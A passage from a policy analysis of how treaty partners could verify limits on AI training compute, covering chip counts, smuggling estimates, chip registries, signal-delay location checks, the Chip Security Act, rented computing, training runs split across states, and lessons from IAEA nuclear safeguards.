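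These tolerances are generous, because Rahman's evader wastes a lot of compute by splitting the chips into groups of 16. An evader who kept all the chips in one building would need only about 200 for 10^25 FLOP and 20 for 10^24, and satellites would be unlikely to notice a building that small. The count of the 2,000-chip state's stock could then be off by 10 per cent for the 10^25 threshold, but only 1 per cent for 10^24. For 10^26 FLOP, a single cluster would need about 2,000 chips, the state's entire stock.

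Faster chips further reduce the number of chips needed. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so about 240 of them would match 544 H100s. Two servers with eight Nvidia B200s each would be enough for 10^24 FLOP.

Inspectors can reach this accuracy for chips that appear in a register by checking a random sample of servers. The 2,000-chip state has 250 servers of eight chips, so 544 missing chips would mean 68 missing servers. Checking eight random servers would give inspectors a better than 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. For the same chance in a state with a million chips, they would have to check about 4,200 of 125,000 servers, which is laborious but possible. At the 10^24 threshold, inspectors would have to detect as few as four missing servers, which would mean checking about 110 servers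 in the small state and about 55,000 in the large one.

A sample can't reveal chips that were never registered. If a small state secretly bought 544 chips, its declared stock would still match its register exactly, and the only trace would be a gap in the accounts of whichever country the chips came from. Those chips would be 0.003 per cent of the world's stock, which was about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The AI Futures Project thought the American and Chinese governments could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, but the remainder would still be over 500 times as many as the 544-chip run needs.

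Verifiers must also check how the chips they have located are used, since a declared data centre could do forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre keep a record of its chips' work and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Rahman's 34-site run would take about 10 million chip-hours over two years. In that time, 2,000 chips provide 35 million, so to rule out a run of that size, verifiers would have to confirm what the chips were doing for nearly three-quarters of the time.

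Aggregate verification can therefore work for states with up to a few thousand chips if the threshold is 10^25 FLOP or higher. Under a threshold of 10^24, it works only for states with a few hundred chips, or for slightly larger ones where inspectors check nearly every server. For a state with a million chips, a count is useful mainly for identifying which sites need monitoring, because its error would have to stay below 0.2 per cent even under a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

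A state with little AI industry is the easiest case. It has few chips to count, and because it has no chip factories, the "made" term is zero. Its legal imports may arrive in a few shipments that verifiers can trace individually. It also has no large legal fleet in which a few hundred extra chips could go unnoticed. Smuggling remains the main uncertainty, and public evidence on it is poor.

### How good the records are

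Epoch AI has published the best public estimate of the world's stock of AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the estimate draws on chip makers' earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI's December 2025 forecast of 15.7 million H100-equivalents is out of date. It now estimates that makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were operating, assuming a three-month lag between sale and use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity over a year. At that rate, the total sold would be around 50 million by the end of 2026.

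About 4 million H100-equivalents were therefore sold but not yet running at the end of 2025. Most were presumably in warehouses, on ships or waiting for a power supply. A verifier with only sales records can't tell these chips from diverted ones.

The estimate has also contained large errors. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, researchers found that they had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent. The mistake was harmless for studying the industry, but it was 1,800 times the size of Rahman's 544-chip network. Treaty verifiers would need the makers' own records of individual chips, which outside researchers don't have.

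#### Customs records

Epoch AI also uses customs data to estimate where chips end up. Since 2022, about 72 per cent of AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself.

Customs records are most useful when verifiers compare both countries' figures for the same trade. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the difference would be worth about 100,000 chips. Two countries' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so the gap is a lead for investigators, not proof of smuggling.

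*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) combines Chinese government records with trade and company data to trace how restricted chips probably reach China. One route was direct purchase by universities. Buyers who don't expect anyone to check may leave such records, but a government running a secret programme would have more reason to avoid leaving them.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, within a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

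Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations as leaving lawful supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales and gives about 700,000. The ranges around the two estimates overlap widely, which is some reassurance, but both depend on press reports.

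The share of smuggling that becomes public is the largest unknown. Epoch AI considered shares from 10 to 80 per cent. If every allegation were true, 300,000 known chips would mean 375,000 in total at 80 per cent and 3 million at 10 per cent.

Two alleged cases, Megaspeed and a scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly nine-tenths of the known total. The other ten add up to only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. Investigators naturally concentrate on big cases, but a state that wanted 544 chips could get them through a small one. One of the smaller known cases involved 1,776 H100s, and a seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

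Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged chip smuggling at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senators from both parties also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

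Huang blamed a supply chain with many tiers, as Cirrone (2026) reported in *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the same difficulty to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. He said that a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and that each sale creates an opportunity for smuggling. A designer's sales ledger may therefore identify only the first buyer.

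An inspection on delivery doesn't rule out smuggling either. Epoch AI lists a $120 million order so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to check the installation, but still includes the chips in its estimate of smuggled stock.

#### Chinese production, older chips and consumer cards

Outsiders know much less about chips that a state makes for itself. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. The B300 is a recent Nvidia chip much faster than an H100, so the range for one company's output in one year spans well over 98,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts from the supply side, and its author could only hope that the American government secretly had a credible estimate of China's total.

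Records of older chips are also incomplete. Epoch AI notes that its ownership data are weaker before 2023 and include Google's TPUs only from that year. About 1,700 of Nvidia's older A100s would match 544 H100s in speed. Rahman points out that an operator could supplement newer, tracked chips with unregistered old ones.

Most chip accounts would leave out consumer graphics cards, because ordinary people buy them for games. The volunteers who trained Pluralis-8B mostly used such cards. At the pace of that run, about 700 similar machines would pass 10^24 FLOP in two years. Reaching 10^25 in that time would take about 7,000, so they would be a very poor way to do it, but a verifier working to the lower threshold can't ignore them.

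### Registries

A chip registry lists individual chips and their owners. Rahman describes one in which owners must report when they acquire, transfer or decommission a chip. The maker would enter each chip's serial number at the factory, and every later sale would update the entry. The owner would stay responsible for the chip until someone confirmed its destruction.

A registry needs no new hardware, so it could include chips already in use if their owners declared them. It mainly helps verifiers by giving them a list to check against a building's contents. Rahman considers it especially useful against distributed training, which needs more chips than a single cluster to reach the same result.

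Retired chips are hard to account for. If owners scrap only 1 per cent of a million chips each year, 10,000 chips leave the register, and inspectors would have to see the remains to be sure that none had gone to a hidden site.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times. If responsibility instead passes along with the chip, each seller can say it did its part. The report covers American export controls, but a treaty registry would face the same problem across more countries. No such registry covers the world's AI chips.

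### Location checks based on signal delay

A registry records where a chip should be. Remote checks can show whether it is somewhere near there, using the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures the round trip.
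4. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip places the chip at most 100 km away.

If a chip replies to a landmark in Singapore after 3 milliseconds, for example, it is within 300 km, assuming the signal travelled through fibre. Signals travel faster through air, so a cautious verifier would allow 450 km. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem nearer. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes the method as harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though much less precise.

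A location check with a margin of several hundred kilometres couldn't separate a small country's chips from its neighbours', since a country of 50,000 square kilometres is only about 250 km across. Landmarks close to the neighbours' data centres would help. Treaty partners mostly need to show that chips are still where they are registered, because a chip that responds from a data centre abroad can't be at a hidden site in the small state.

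IAPS, an AI policy think tank, concludes that software alone could do this cheaply on chips in the near future, and recommends combining it with a central registry. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key could answer from a different place, so the method probably needs chips with better tamper protection.

A chip that doesn't respond is also a problem, because it may be broken, switched off, offline for security reasons or hidden. Rahman expects that the authorities would be alerted if a large number of chips stopped responding. But 544 unresponsive chips in a fleet of a million would be hard to distinguish from ordinary faults, so inspectors would have to examine every unresponsive chip individually.

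CSET assessed physical, postal and video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating chips remotely. It found that only signal-delay checks and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. CSET recommends remote checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, run by a certified third party. It warns that remote checks have serious shortcomings, and expects them to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs but not to stop smuggling.

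#### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covers chips in the export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090 and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The department could choose the mechanism, such as remote location checks or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that audits at regular intervals would give owners time to move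 chips before the inspectors arrived. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to the random samples described above, which work only if nobody can bring in borrowed servers for the inspection.

By early December 2026, senators were considering the bill and two others on chip security for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

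Industry has given mixed signals about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that they could implement the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm Foster's account.

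Even if it passes, the act would fall well short of a treaty registry. It applies to chips abroad, but about 72 per cent of computing capacity has gone to the United States. It also covers only exports under American control, not chips that China makes for itself. Its reports would go to the American government, so other treaty partners would have to trust the results or negotiate access to them.

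### Time-limited licences

A stronger measure would make a missing chip stop working. Under offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, which the owner must renew periodically with a governing authority. The authority would refuse renewal if the owner couldn't show where the chip was. The chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection, because the owner can load the new licence by hand.

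Expiring licences would let verifiers count chips less accurately. Rahman's 544 chips take 740 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If their licences expired after 90 days, an evader would need at least 4,500 chips to do the same work, or about 1,600 in a single cluster. Verifiers counting a state's 100,000 chips could then tolerate an error of more than 1 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, even if the evader used a single cluster.

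This requires hardware that resists tampering. One design that Ansari reviews would put about 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, and each block would count down a usage allowance as the chip computes. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. H100s already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

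Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another 4 years to become widespread. If companies started at the end of 2026, widespread use would come between 2032 and 2034. The Chip Security Act requires only a way to detect diversion, so it wouldn't force makers to build chips that stop working.

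Existing chips would remain a gap, because makers face the same firmware limits as with fixed sets. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about attaching a separate secure processor to existing chips, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years. But owners would have to hand over their chips to have the processor attached, so it would help only with chips that verifiers have already found.

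Rapid growth in the world's chip stock solves less of this problem than it seems to. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will be about 6 per cent of the total after three years. But those that haven't worn out will still exist, and a hidden run needs only a few hundred.

### Whether ownership is too concentrated to hide

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, argue that fears about distributed training are overstated. They told Transformer in 2025 (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*) that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could monitor those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips are installed, and companies that rent out computing power know who their large customers are.

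Later figures support the premise. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. A short list is probably enough to identify the companies that could train the next frontier model.

The argument is much weaker for a fixed threshold. The other 29 per cent amounted to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, over 10,000 times as many as Rahman's 544-chip network. Many owners who could never compete at the frontier could still pass 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Pilz also expected an evader to need large new fibre-optic links, whose construction would be easy to see. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, has since been trained without such links, but nobody has shown that a much larger model could be.

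Concentration still helps verifiers, because they can account for most of the world's chips by dealing with a few cooperative companies and then focus on the rest. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls keep chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to take part.

### Whether counting chips requires control over all computing

Critics object that this kind of accounting can't stay limited. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that it would demand control over all computing. A Tech Policy Press article criticizing the Chip Security Act makes a more practical version of the objection. It argues that a chip's location means little unless you know who is using it, and that finding out would take vast infrastructure, international cooperation and intensive verification, a level of control that the article says "does not exist".

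Scher and Thiergart would have verifiers count only specialised AI chips, and could exclude sites with only a few. Laptops, phones and most office servers would be left out. The chips are expensive and come from few makers, so governments would be regulating an industry that already keeps detailed sales records.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, answers the worry about surveillance by saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That may reassure a chip's owner, but a foreign government trying to confirm that a state has no hidden chips can't rely on a rival's companies to decide which discrepancies to report. An international system would need an independent body with access to the underlying records, so it would be more intrusive than the American bill.

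Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that any single point of control will be circumvented, and cites a grey market growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. This is a stronger objection to export controls than to accounting, because an account still works after chips get through if verifiers learn how many did and where they are. But the same agencies would have to do the counting, and the American bureau that enforces export controls has "extremely constrained resources", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

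The strength of Mueller's objection depends on the training threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, verifiers would be looking for thousands of chips, and counting large and medium-sized purchases would be enough. At 10^25 FLOP, they would need to trace a few hundred chips. At 10^24 FLOP, they would be looking for two to four servers, and would have to consider old chips, university laboratories and rooms full of gaming computers. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling and an agreement lowers its threshold to match, the count will have to cover more and more ordinary computing.

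## Rented computing and runs that cross borders

Even a perfect count of the chips in a state would not show how much computing the state can use, because its agencies and companies can rent chips in another country. Inspectors there would find every chip in its registered place.

Renting also shortens a run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. At Macrocosmos's rental price for newer chips, the run would cost about $10 million, a third of Rahman's estimate for a hidden network that reaches the same total in two years. When the lease ended, the renter would have a trained model but no chips, so a yearly count of its chips would show nothing wrong.

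### The American rule on remote access

American export controls barely restricted rented computing until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, decided in 2009 that they did not cover supplying computing capacity over the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips in Malaysia that exporters needed a licence to ship to China.

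Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company with about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, drew attention to the gap. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. It also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), so Chinese customers may have been using even the chips that Nvidia did find. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

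The American rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

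"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it processes, so an H100 scores about 15,800 and the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 15 days and 10^25 in five months. The rule may hold back a company that wants to compete at the frontier, but its threshold is far too high for an agreement with a low training limit.

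Two of its features would be useful in a treaty. It covers changes of use, so a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies years after buying its chips may need a licence, even if its operator had no part in the original export. It also adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one. That should cover a cloud company that divides a customer's work among its own buildings. It is less clear whether it covers a customer who rents from several unrelated companies and joins the sites with its own training software. Morrison Foerster lists the method of adding up sites among the points companies should consider commenting on.

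The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The rule therefore treats chips differently depending on the customer's parent company, the country the chips are in and the buyer's nationality.

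Nvidia has reportedly tried a cruder test, telling foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). If revenue is proportional to chips, a provider with 100,000 chips could pass and still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies.

### One run in five states

Suppose an agreement bans runs above 10^25 FLOP. Its drafters know that a single cluster of about 200 H100s could do such a run in two years, so they require a full search of any state with more than 150 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

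Suppose one operator places Rahman's 34 sites of 16 chips in five states, with seven sites in each of four states and six in the fifth. Four states then have 112 chips unaccounted for and the fifth has 96. All five states pass verification, although the operator's 544 chips can together reach 10^25 FLOP within the two years. The host governments may not know about the run, since the operator could use a different local company in each state. Distance would not prevent the run either, since Palanciyan and colleagues trained a small model on supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States.

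The operator gains less from the other four states than the chip count suggests. In Rahman's results, seven such sites reach 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of local-equivalent compute. Nearly five times as many sites only triple that figure and only double the quality-adjusted compute. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, any one of the five states would contain a violation, and the mistake would be the 150-chip limit.

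To guard against pooling, a national limit has to be divided by the number of states that might host parts of one run. Each state could have at most 108 chips unaccounted for if there were five possible hosts, and 27 if there were twenty. With twenty possible hosts, a state with 2,000 chips would need a count accurate to within about 1.4 per cent, compared with 27 per cent if it were the only possible host.

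Caps on a state's declared chips have the same weakness. Scher and Thiergart imagine twenty sites of 5,000 H100s each. If five states each hosted four of these sites, each state would have 20,000 chips and stay under a cap of, say, 25,000. Ignoring any efficiency lost by splitting the run across sites, one state's chips would need 19 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, while all five states' chips together would need four.

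A training run that crosses borders may be legitimate. Kryś and colleagues point out that low-communication methods can let owners of private data contribute to a model without sending the data abroad, which could make it easier for states to cooperate. Verifiers would have to distinguish declared joint projects from hidden ones.

### Runs that belong to nobody in particular

In a volunteer network, the chips may be in many countries without anyone trying to evade a limit. Covenant-72B, a run that no government ordered, used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP and had 17 contributing sites on average. If each site had been in a different country, the average host country would have accounted for 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 3 per cent of the proposed ban threshold.

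For now, the company that organises the network is the natural party to hold responsible. It chooses the model, writes the software and usually decides which machines may join, so its home state could require it to declare the whole run. This arrangement would stop working if networks became fully decentralised. In the design Kryś and colleagues describe, machines join without anyone's approval, and other machines check their work by cryptographic proof. Each state could then answer only for the contributors on its own territory, and would depend on them to report what they had joined.

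Open networks are easier to find than a secret government run because they have to recruit strangers. Verifiers could read the instructions for joining, and might be able to join and observe how large the run was. If the network publishes its model, every state can use it, including those that contributed nothing. Assigning the run to a state would then settle who should have declared it, but would reveal little about which states had gained the capability.

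### Five ways to assign the same chips

A data centre in state A might hold 1,000 chips that an investment company from state B owns and a cloud company from state C operates. A developer from state D could rent them for a training run that also uses chips elsewhere.

| Count by | Who answers for the chips | Evidence needed | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | State A | Chip register, inspections, location checks | Chips that the state's companies own or rent abroad |
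| Owner | State B | Sales records, company registers | Rented chips, and owners hidden behind front companies |
| Operator | State C | Cloud companies' records | Chips that owners run for themselves, and the customer's identity |
| Customer | State D | Contracts, and identity checks up to the ultimate parent | Chips the customer owns, and several customers who are really one |
| Training run | Whoever directs the run | Logs of the work and of data exchanged between sites | Any part of the run at a site nobody has found |

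International law supports more than one basis for jurisdiction. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, distinguish a state's claim to govern what happens on its territory from its claim to govern its own nationals, including companies, wherever they act. These claims can overlap, and whether a state can enforce one depends on its power, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

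Richardson and colleagues also examined a sample of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but 48 per cent by investment value. Counting by operator would therefore give the American government a view of a large share of the computing on other states' territory. But the researchers could not identify an operator for 53 per cent of the projects, or 36 per cent by value. The data end in 2024, and investment is only a rough substitute for computing capacity, but any count by operator that relied on public sources would have a very large gap.

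Counting by training run is the only method that measures what training thresholds limit, but it is also the hardest to carry out. According to Ansari, computer programs have recognised AI training in cooperative data centres with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against customers who disguise their work, and their accuracy falls when a run is divided among cloud providers. Ansari cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory have been hidden as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. To know which jobs to add up, an inspector would need records of customers and sites.

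### Why states would need to share records

Each state in the example holds different evidence. A's inspectors can see the chips, B's company register lists the owner, C's cloud company has the contract, and D can identify who controls the developer. If the states count separately and by different methods, they can miss the chips or count them twice. If A counts only chips that its own companies own and B counts only chips on its territory, neither counts the 1,000 chips. If A counts by territory and D by customer, both count them, and the world total is too high.

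A shared record would avoid both errors by keeping one entry for each group of chips, listing its location, owner, operator and customers, and the chip-hours each customer used. States could then add up the same entries in whatever way a rule required. Chip-hours are needed because a customer may rent many chips briefly, so the number it holds on one date doesn't show how much computing it has done.

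In the five-state example, adding the national gaps would reveal 544 missing chips. The total alone would be weak evidence, since fifty honest states missing 20 chips each would together be missing 1,000. Serial numbers would make the evidence much stronger. If the record showed that the missing chips in all five states were the same model and that one reseller had sold them within a few months, inspectors would have a lead that no single state could have seen.

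### Objections to sharing

States may see such a record as an infringement of their sovereignty. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures within a day of the American rule (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). One government had made that rule for everyone else's data centres, and a record that all parties could consult would be easier to defend. But the parties would still learn much about each other's industry, and Ansari notes that some countries already suspect that compute governance is a cover for "AI protectionism" and American dominance. He contrasts the powers that some proposals would give chip-producing states, such as switching off chips remotely, with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works with its members' consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. A shared record that gave no one the power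 to disable anything would be closer to the agency's model.

Commercial secrecy is harder to address. A list of who rented how many chips, and when, would reveal to rivals which companies were about to release a large model. Privacy law may also restrict what European providers can send to a foreign body. A neutral office could hold the full entries and show states only the totals and the cases that crossed a limit, though every party would have to trust it. Hardware may eventually reduce the need for trust by letting a developer prove that a run stayed under a threshold without revealing the model, but Ansari judges that current versions are not ready for clusters of hundreds or thousands of chips. He also warns that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry.

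States outside the agreement would leave the largest gap. If only the United States and China joined, about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, or some 3.6 million H100-equivalents, would be in other countries. A customer turned away by a provider in a member state could look for a provider in one of those countries. Members could still record the chips they sold to non-members and the computing their own companies rented abroad, but they could not see how a company in a non-member state used chips it owned there.

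The American approach is to pressure such states. Under the new rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence requirements, according to Stan. This works best on countries that depend on American trade or chips. Export controls that keep chips in few countries would also help, because a shared record will need more members as more countries acquire large data centres.

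## Reaching a judgement about a whole state

Treaty partners who search for sites, count chips and compare records will still find gaps, and they will have to decide whether a state with a small gap is honest. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, makes a similar decision about most of the world's states every year. It once checked little beyond what states declared, but changed its methods after missing a secret weapons programme.

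### From declared plants to whole states

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The main method is material accounting. The state reports how much material each plant holds, receives and sends out, and inspectors check that it is all there, much as verifiers would count chips.

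Inspectors plan their work around a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for material lost in processing.

According to the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), these agreements gave the agency the right and duty to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In practice, inspectors concentrated for many years on declared material and plants. In 1991, after the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme.

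The agency could adopt some remedies under its existing powers, such as using satellite images and testing environmental samples for traces of nuclear material. Others needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts the protocol must report on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, and on the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples elsewhere in the country.

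The IAEA now judges each state's nuclear activities as a whole, an approach it calls the state-level concept. Its strongest finding is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw this conclusion only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material, misused a declared plant or had undeclared material or activities. It first did so in 1999. For a state without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* allows only the weaker finding that declared material remained in peaceful activities.

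Even the IAEA's broader conclusion about a state is an inference from finding no signs of undeclared nuclear activity. The agency told its members in its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that it offers "credible assurance" because absolute assurance is impossible.

Reaching that conclusion takes a long time. For 2025, the agency drew it for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements in force, according to the EU (2026). The IAEA's total for 2024 was also 75. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Even with that work, 26 years after the first broader conclusion, it could give full assurance about just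 over half of the states that had accepted the extra checks. A new AI inspectorate would probably need years before it could give comparable assurance.

### States with little to declare

A state with almost no AI chips would expect lighter checks, which the IAEA has tried with states that have almost no nuclear material. Since 1974 such states have been able to sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most safeguards procedures. Under the original text, a state did not have to list the material it held or accept inspectors.

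In 2005 the agency's board recognised this weakness and approved a new text. States that sign it must still submit an initial list of their material, report imports and exports every year, give early notice of any nuclear plant and let inspectors in. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports 86 states with the new text and 13 with the old one. The agency says it can no longer draw any conclusion about those 13.

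An AI agreement could use the revised terms almost unchanged. A small state would list its AI chips, report chip imports and exports each year, give notice before building a large data centre, and accept visits. These duties would be a small burden. If the state promised only a short declaration, nobody could vouch for it, as with the 13 states.

### Working out how a state could cheat

The IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to decide what to check in each state. Its staff list every technically plausible way the state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material and estimate how long each would take. For example, a state with only a power reactor could divert spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant. Inspectors would then look for signs of that work, perhaps by taking samples at research institutes.

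The staff consider technical facts about the state, such as its nuclear industry, and how well it cooperates with inspectors. They do not judge whether it wants a weapon. This limit matters for an AI agreement because the partners would be tempted to search their rivals harder than their friends.

The same analysis for a small state, under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, might look like this.

| Path | Computing time | Where evidence might appear |
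|---|---|---|
| Secret use of a declared data centre with 2,000 H100s | 2 months | Records of the chips' work |
| One hidden site with 200 H100s | 2 years | Another country's chip records; insiders |
| 34 hidden sites with 16 chips each | 2 years | The same, plus more premises and staff |
| Part of a network spread over five states | 2 years | Comparison of the five states' records |
| Renting 10,000 H100s abroad | 2 weeks | Cloud companies' customer records |

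The IAEA puts paths of two years or less in its "near term" class, which gets the most frequent and intensive checks. Every path in the table falls in or very near that class once the state has the chips. The IAEA can safely spend less effort on a state without a nuclear industry, because building one would take years. The lack of an AI industry is weaker evidence that a state is harmless, because the state can buy finished chips.

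To estimate these times, the IAEA and experts from 13 member states, including Russia and the United States, defined a model undeclared plant with standard processing times. Parties to an AI agreement could define a model hidden network in the same way, perhaps starting from Rahman's simulator. They would then argue about its assumptions once, instead of every time they assessed a state.

### Where chips differ from plutonium

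Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in two ways. Each chip can carry a serial number, so inspectors can count chips exactly, while a plant that handles nuclear material as powder or liquid can only measure it with some error. Also, few companies make advanced chips, whereas any state with a reactor produces plutonium in its spent fuel.

In most other ways, chips are harder to verify than nuclear material. Someone who steals plutonium a little at a time, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion, must eventually gather about 8 kg in one place to make a weapon. Distributed training lets an operator use chips where they are, so the plan never needs one special building that inspectors could find.

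Nuclear work leaves particles that inspectors can find after the equipment has gone. A server gives off heat and noise while it runs, but once the owner removes it, the room looks like any other. Inspectors who find an AI chip also learn little about its purpose, because universities, hospitals and film studios have good reasons to own one, whereas hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has a reason to own plutonium.

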